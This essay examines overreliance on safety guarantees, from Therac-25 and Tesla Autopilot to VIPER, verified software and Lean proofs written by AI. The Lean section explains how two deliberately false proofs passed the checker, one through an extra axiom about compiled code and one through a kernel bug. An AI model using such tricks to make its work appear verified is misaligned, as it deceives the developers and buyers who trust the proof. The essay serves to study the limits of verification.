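The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died as a result. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by the software safety researchers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner.

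AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, gave hospitals explicit assurances. After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver its electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers said it could not. When a patient in Washington State developed burns, the company wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused them. In Texas, engineers who examined the machine after an overdose in March 1986 told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into use on 7 April, and it overdosed another patient four days later.

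AECL's 1983 safety analysis covered hardware failures but excluded any remaining software errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification. Excluding software errors mattered more for this machine than for earlier ones because AECL had removed independent hardware safeguards and relied on software instead.

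The older Therac-20 turned out to have a similar software error. When it occurred, the hardware blew a fuse or stopped the beam, and nobody was hurt. Because the hardware had prevented injuries, the older machine's record was not good evidence that the software was safe.

An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had understood from her training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. Her testimony is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that an assurance shaped what a user believed, but she gave it after the accident. Habit could also explain what operators did. The machine often stopped with cryptic messages unrelated to safety, so they had learned to press a key and carry on. In the first Texas accident, the screen displayed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator resumed treatment.

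After the second Texas accident, the hospital's physicist and the operator were no longer convinced that the machine was safe, and they worked at it until they could reproduce the fault. It appeared when someone corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds. AECL's engineers had not reproduced it, partly because they typed too slowly.

### Tesla's Autopilot outside its conditions

The NTSB investigated several fatal crashes in which drivers used Autopilot away from the motorway-type roads it was meant for, stopped paying attention, or both. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In Delray Beach in 2019, another Tesla hit a crossing lorry on a similar road.

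In both cases, the board blamed the driver's inattention and a design that permitted it. In the second, it also blamed Tesla for failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. The board had recommended such limits to six manufacturers in 2017, and by early 2020 all but Tesla had replied.

These drivers did not necessarily think the car could handle anything. In 2018, a driver in Mountain View, California, was killed when Autopilot steered his car into a barrier while he was probably playing a game on his phone. He had told his family that Autopilot had previously steered towards the same barrier. Since he already knew about the failure, better information about the system's limits could hardly have helped him, but a car that required him to pay attention might have.

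快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Electrek, describes a crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee survived and later explained his actions in court.

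McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to brake for an obstacle. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the car's control of its speed. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and decided that it should pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

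Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million. According to 快科技, they mainly argue that very large penalties discourage useful innovation and exceed a limit in Florida law. Even a complete victory for Tesla on those grounds would not settle whether McGee had misunderstood the system. His testimony is good evidence that he had, but a driver who has killed someone may find it easier to say he trusted a machine too much than to say he knowingly took a risk.

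### Beliefs inferred from outcomes

Investigators choose their cases because something went wrong. They often find that the same fault or misunderstanding had occurred before without causing an accident.

| Case | Best evidence of what people believed | Earlier or similar events without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Investigators' inference, with no survivors | 13 losses of airspeed in which the aircraft stayed within safe limits |
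| Asiana 214 | Statements by three surviving pilots | Other 777 pilots who misunderstood HOLD |
| 737 MAX | Boeing's assessment, written beforehand | An earlier Lion Air crew that used the right procedure |
| Therac-25 | The company's letters and an operator's testimony | A similar error in the Therac-20, which hardware made harmless |
| Benavides v. Tesla | The driver's testimony | Not established |

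This makes it hard to tell whether a belief contributed to an accident. Suppose that 60 out of 100 crews think their aircraft cannot stall, and that one of the 100 crashes. If the belief has no effect on safety, there is a 60% chance that the crew that crashed held it. If the belief triples the risk, the chance is 82%. Even if investigators could be certain that the crew held the belief, this would barely help them tell whether it had raised the risk.

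BEA was aware of this problem, so its human factors team used 13 earlier incidents to examine whether another crew in the same position would have responded the same way. The answer was partly yes for the stall warning, which other crews had also doubted. But the aircraft in those incidents roughly held their altitude or descended, whereas this one climbed until it stalled. Disbelief in the warning therefore can't fully explain the accident, although it may have removed the crew's last chance to recover.

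Official bodies can also reach different judgements about cause from the same facts. In April 2023, a French court cleared Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447. It found that they had been imprudent but, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), saw no certain causal link with the accident. In May 2026, the Paris appeals court convicted both companies. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), and ordered each to pay the maximum fine of €225,000. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* adds that the court pointed to known risks, including icing of the probes and inadequate training. The investigators had listed the crew's actions among the causes. How much of the accident is attributed to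 misplaced trust therefore depends on which body's judgement is used.

Accident reports are better evidence of how a safeguard can mislead people than of how often it does. A survey of pilots would not have revealed that a stall warning could stop sounding during a deep stall, or that two switches had to be off at the same time for the autothrottle to hold speed.

### Accidents that did not happen

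Accident reports don't cover the stalls that flight computers prevented. Suppose that a fleet without stall protection would have ten stall accidents over some period. Protection prevents nine of them, but pilots who trust it too much cause a new one, so the fleet has two accidents instead of ten. Investigators who study those two will find overreliance in half of them and may conclude that the protection is dangerous, although it has reduced accidents by 80%.

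Investigators did report on one flight in which the protections prevented a stall. In January 2009, less than five months before the loss of flight 447, an Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost almost all its thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The aircraft remained in normal law, and the NTSB found that its protections let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. He flew the last part of the approach more slowly than he intended, and an unprotected aircraft would have been much closer to a stall at that speed. The guarantee's assumptions held, and relying on it helped to save everyone.

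Accident statistics published by Airbus also support the use of flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load. The rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is several times lower for aircraft with computerised controls and this protection than for the generation before them. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, and newer aircraft differ in other ways, such as their displays, their age and the airlines that fly them. But even if protection accounts for only part of the difference, accidents caused by pilots trusting it too much are too few to cancel the benefit.

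For partial automation in cars, the equivalent count is much less certain. In January 2017, the US road safety regulator closed its inquiry into the Williston crash and reported that Teslas had crashed almost 40% less often after the company installed the steering function. Two years later, Quality Control Systems, a small research firm that had sued to obtain the data, found that the mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59% after the installation. Neither figure measures how safe it is to drive with Autopilot on, because the data showed only whether a car had the function, not when its driver used it.

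## Verified software and the claims made for it

The safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded software errors, which formal verification is meant to rule out. Companies have sold verified hardware and software since the 1980s, and testers have searched some of it for faults. Their results show which faults the proofs prevented and where others remained. Unlike most of the evidence so far, this evidence concerns real proofs. But advertisements and headlines record only what people claimed for a proof, which may differ from what buyers believed.

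### The VIPER microprocessor

VIPER was a microprocessor for uses where a failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls and nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence research station, designed it in the 1980s. The station's director called it "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to an article in *The Independent* reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991).

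To justify that description, the designers had to show that the chip's circuits did what its specification required. They described VIPER at four levels of detail, from the effect of each instruction down to individual logic gates, and planned to prove that the levels agreed. NASA commissioned an outside review. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) found gaps in the chain:

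| Levels compared | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and major states (phases such as fetching an instruction) | Proof by hand | Invalid, because the description of the major states contained errors |
| Instructions and major states, after corrections | Proof checked by computer | Complete, but not part of the final argument |
| Instructions and blocks (the chip's main parts) | Computer-assisted proof | Unfinished |
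| Blocks and logic gates | Simulation of more than 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

The one complete proof took Avra Cohn of Cambridge University six months and over a million elementary logical steps. But it did not connect the specification to the circuits, because the designers had created the major states only to help with the proofs. The arithmetic unit was especially hard to check, because the number of patterns needed to test an adder grows exponentially with its size. The designers tested four-bit slices of the 32-bit arithmetic unit and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit.

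Even a complete proof would not have covered some of the features that made VIPER suitable for dangerous jobs. For instance, the chip halts if its memory doesn't respond in time, but the top-level specification did not include that event. No one showed, either, that the operation the specification called addition would add signed numbers correctly.

Brock and Hunt concluded that the evidence did not support the claim of a proof. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote in a foreword to their report that he was still confident in the design because of informal arguments, simulations and tests of real chips. But he accepted that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a proof of a physical device.

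By then, customers had committed money to the chip. Charter Technologies held the commercial licence, and an Australian company, Teknis, was building a railway signalling system around it. Cohn had warned in May 1988 that the claims "could have catastrophic results" if people took them to mean the design could not fail. Charter said it did not see her report until mid-1989. A *Computer Weekly* article, reproduced in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990), reports that Teknis threatened to sue. The ministry replied that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words used" and that nothing is absolutely fail-safe.

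In January 1991, Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that nobody had proved the design. The ministry denied the allegations. Charter went out of business that spring and dropped the case, so no court decided what a seller may call a proof. The notice for a talk by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2003), who has studied such disputes, refers to "the first litigation centering on the meaning of mathematical 'proof'".

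In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) traces the controversy to a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of proof. In *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996), he distinguishes formal proof, whose authority comes from logic, from rigorous argument, whose authority comes from mathematics. He urges specialists to resist the commercial and regulatory temptation to claim certainty. A generous definition of proof might include the informal arguments Kershaw had confidence in, but hardly a set of test patterns that nobody had shown to be complete.

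Charter and Teknis therefore erred by believing what the sellers told them about the design, of which the sellers had no finished proof, and not by reading a guarantee too broadly. An independent check of the proof can protect a buyer from that mistake, but careful reading of the terms can't. A chip can still be sound without a finished proof, and in 1990 the ministry knew of no VIPER chip that had failed and no fault in its design.

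### The dispute over program proofs

Kershaw's point about physical devices came from a debate that was already a decade old. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs would never do for programs what they do for mathematics. Mathematicians accept a theorem because other people read its proof, explain it, use it and find its mistakes. A proof that a program works is long and dull, so few people would do this. De Millo and colleagues added that programs keep changing and that the specifications of many real programs are complex.

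The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied the same year. In a note about his *Letter to the Editor*, he says the paper made some excellent observations, but objects that it contrasted sensible engineering with a view of verification "advocated only by its most naive proponents". He concedes that there were quite a few such proponents.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish what follows from a description of a machine, but that only observation can establish that a real machine fits the description. Defenders replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that engineers also design bridges with mathematical models. Yet at least one seller was making the claim Fetzer attacked. VIPER's marketing from the same year promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification.

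Neither objection settles how many faults a proof removes in practice. For that, people had to test verified software.

### Where testers found the faults

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Its developers proved that the translation preserves what the source code does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers and looked for results that disagreed. They found errors in every compiler they tested, but CompCert's were all in parts that the proof did not cover, such as the stage that first reads the source code. They found none in its verified optimisation stages after about six years of processor time. Because the same method had found errors in those stages of the other compilers, this is strong evidence that the proof made the difference.

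In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues report 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. The researchers found none in the verified protocols. Most arose where verified code interacted with unverified components, such as the operating system or the network. For example, one system's proof assumed that the network would not deliver a message twice, but the real network could.

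If all the bugs found in a program are outside the code covered by a proof, that is impressive only if the proof covered a lot of the code. Suppose that 16 bugs are placed at random in a program. If the proof covers 10% of the code, there is a 19% chance that all 16 are outside it. If it covers half, the chance is about 1 in 65,000.

HACL\* is a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by one of its developers, draws on nine years of its use. The library's tools generated 135,000 lines of code from verified source and added 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. If bugs were equally common everywhere, about 1 in 76 would be in the connecting code, but that is where users usually found them. The connecting code has to suit many kinds of machine, which may make it unusually error-prone and would explain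 part of the difference. The developers also twice found mistakes in the specifications, and had to change both the code and the proofs.

### When the proved property survives the attack

The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, which Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, worked without violating any proven property. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. Researchers had proved years earlier that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides.

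The phone begins to use the key after the third message. If the attacker blocks the phone's reply, the access point sends the third message again. Many devices then installed the same key a second time and reset the counter that makes each packet's encryption different. Two packets, *m*₁ and *m*₂, could therefore go out in encrypted form as *m*₁ ⊕ *k* and *m*₂ ⊕ *k*, with the same string of bits *k*. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the encrypted packets cancels *k*:

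(*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

An attacker who can guess one packet can then read the other without learning the key. The proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it did not rule this out. Someone who heard that the exchange was proved secure and concluded that nobody nearby could read her messages would have assumed that a guarantee about the key also covered the data.

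### seL4 and the unhackable drone

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware and keeps programs apart. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code.

The seL4 kernel's developers published the assumptions behind their proof. The 2009 proof showed that the kernel's C code meets its specification, provided that the compiler, hand-written assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware all work correctly. Later work removed the need to assume a correct compiler for some processors, and added proofs that a properly configured kernel keeps programs from interfering with one another.

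The US defence research agency DARPA then used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter. It gave professional hackers access to one part of the helicopter's computer, but in six weeks they could not get from there into the parts critical to flight. *Quanta Magazine* covered the project under the headline *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), and other headlines called the drones unhackable.

The test supports the guarantee, because the kernel is designed to keep programs apart. But the word "unhackable" extends that guarantee from the kernel to the whole aircraft. The kernel can't prevent an attacker from jamming the navigation signal, stealing an operator's password or exploiting a mistake in the flight program. An engineer can work this out from the published assumptions, but the headline alone doesn't give readers enough information to do so. Nobody seems to have asked readers what they took "unhackable"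 to mean.

### An argument over verified cryptography

In February 2026, experts argued publicly about how much such a claim covers. libcrux is a newer cryptographic library from Cryspen, where Bhargavan works. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen promised "the highest level of assurance" in its publicity. Symbolic Software took this to mean that libcrux was safe to use and free of bugs, and reported several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries.

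Bhargavan replied that not all of libcrux was verified, that its documentation listed the parts that were, and that nobody had found a bug in those parts. He also wrote that he had learned to resist simplifying guarantees for a larger audience, and that Cryspen was revising its documentation.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) eventually counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves, such as a wrong constant. These are harder for a user to guard against, because knowing which files the proof covers lets her test the unverified code more carefully but doesn't help her if the specification is wrong.

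Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how they handled these failures, including how clearly they explained what their proofs covered. A company can therefore fix part of the problem by describing its proofs more clearly, without proving anything new.

### What Lean checks

Proofs on the scale of seL4's used to cost too much for most software, but AI can now write many of them. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) argues that they are urgently needed because AI is rewriting the world's software and nobody is formally verifying the result. He created Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to read it. This answers part of De Millo and colleagues' objection. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's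 Last Theorem has 13 million lines, far more than mathematicians could read and discuss in the usual way.

Someone who receives a Lean proof can check it with increasing care, as Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains:

| Check | What it establishes | What the reader still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue ticks beside the theorem | The kernel accepted a proof based on the definitions and axioms in use | That the files it builds on have no gaps or false axioms |
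| List of axioms | No part of the proof depends on a gap or an added axiom | The authors of those files |
| lean4checker | The stored proof passes when the kernel checks it again | That nobody has tampered with the files in a sophisticated way |
| Comparator | The proof passes in isolation and matches a separately written theorem | The kernel, the isolation and the wording of the theorem |

The blue ticks are enough for everyday work by honest authors. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which need stronger checks. A developer who accepts an unreviewed AI-generated proof because of the ticks is therefore relying on them in conditions they were not meant for.

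Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short false proof of the theorem beside the blue ticks that Lean displays for an accepted proof. The proof exploited a function that extracts a piece of text. For one unusual request, the function returned an empty text under Lean's logic, but its compiled version returned the whole original. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The proof's list of axioms exposed the trick, because it included an extra axiom stating that the output of compiled code is correct.

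The other false proof could defeat every check in the table. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel itself, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after someone reported it, according to the account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that an independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, so a second checker gives less protection against someone who sets out to fool both.

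Both proofs were deliberate tricks, so they are weak evidence that a proof written in good faith will turn out false. Reviewers could also see the trick in Kumar's proof. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, two people disagree about whether a false proof will survive both human and AI review within a year.

### Theorems that do not say what someone meant

Even a perfect checker establishes only that a proof supports the theorem as written. In January 2026, a project to formalise number theory needed an inequality, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof quickly proved a misstated version of it. Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that Lean had treated the numbers in the exponent of *n*^(3/2) as whole numbers and rounded 3/2 down to 1, so the statement contained *n* where the mathematicians meant *n*^(3/2). When *n* is 100, *n*^(3/2) is 1,000.

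An AI tool wrote the statement, and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, did not review it carefully enough. The statement passed Lean's automatic checks and "looked" right. Tao suggests that a person writing the proof might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy, while an AI tool may not.

Tao considers this a minor delay, since the project's contributors would have found the mistake when they tried to use the inequality. But if nothing else builds on the theorem about a piece of verified software, its buyers may not notice a wrong specification until the software does harm. In the capture the flag experiment, most participants' answers were wrong when a specification allowed a loss, which suggests that reading the specification is not a reliable safeguard.

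Some organisations now have people check the formal statements and software check the proofs. For a benchmark of open mathematical problems, Epoch AI used AI to write the formal statements for 17 of the problems and had a mathematician review whether each one matched the original problem. A program called Comparator then checks any proof a model submits. The Lean community's checklist for people who announce proofs, *Did you prove it?*, also includes the question of whether their work proves what they claim.

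A theorem can also be correct but conditional. After OpenAI's AI found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* announced that the company had "formally verified the result in Lean 4". The company's theorem assumes a deep result in number theory and derives the counterexample from it. This is useful and gives no reason to doubt the counterexample, but anyone who thought Lean had checked the whole argument would have overlooked that assumption.

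### A bug in a program with a proof

lean-zip is a program for compressing files that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. Slides from Lean (2026) describe this as having "proved the code correct", and print a theorem beside the claim. In simplified form, it is:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

In the April 2026 version, the theorem holds for any data smaller than one gigabyte. It would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged, since it does not require the compressed file to be smaller. It covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, so it may not cover a file from an attacker. Other proofs cover more of the program, including its handling of the standard compression format.

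The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes a test that ran lean-zip almost 106 million times on automatically generated inputs. The test found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could be marked as containing several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code every Lean program needs to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*, but the sum wrapped around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write past the end of them. Every Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime works.

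John Regehr, who helped to test CompCert, wrote that his experience had been very similar (regehr, 2026). But the lean-zip result is weaker evidence about the value of proofs than the CompCert result. Lean prevents many memory faults even in programs with no proofs, so an unproved Lean program might have done as well. The test also checked mainly for crashes and memory faults, while the theorem above is about getting the right data back. A fairer test would compare lean-zip's output with that of an unproved program in the same language.

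The post's title could also mislead people in the opposite direction from "proved the code correct". Someone who reads only the title may conclude that the proof was wrong and such proofs are worthless, although both bugs were outside what the lean-zip proof covered.

De Moura expects verified components to make larger systems easier to trust. He argues that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". A participant in a forum thread on his essay quotes this argument and calls it a mistake. The condition is hard to meet because a shared specification would have to include everything one component needs from another. The archive reader in lean-zip had no proved specification, and most of the faults in the three distributed systems also occurred where verified code met unverified code.

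### How developers respond to a proof

No published experiment seems to have tested how developers treat AI-written code that comes with a proof. Tao, an expert, described checking a formal statement too lightly, but this is a single self-reported case and it involved a theorem in mathematics. Before testing lean-zip, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation because an AI tester that knew the code was verified might give up early. This precaution suggests that a proof might discourage testing, but that remains a guess because no tester saw the theorems.

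Bhargavan describes a better response, in which verification lets reviewers concentrate on the unverified parts. Researchers could test this by planting faults in an unproved part of AI-written code, giving programmers the same code with or without its proof, and recording where they spend their time. Reviewers who understood the proof would spend more time on the unproved part and find more of the faults. If reviewers with the proof found fewer faults than those without it, the guarantee would have made them worse at finding faults it doesn't cover.
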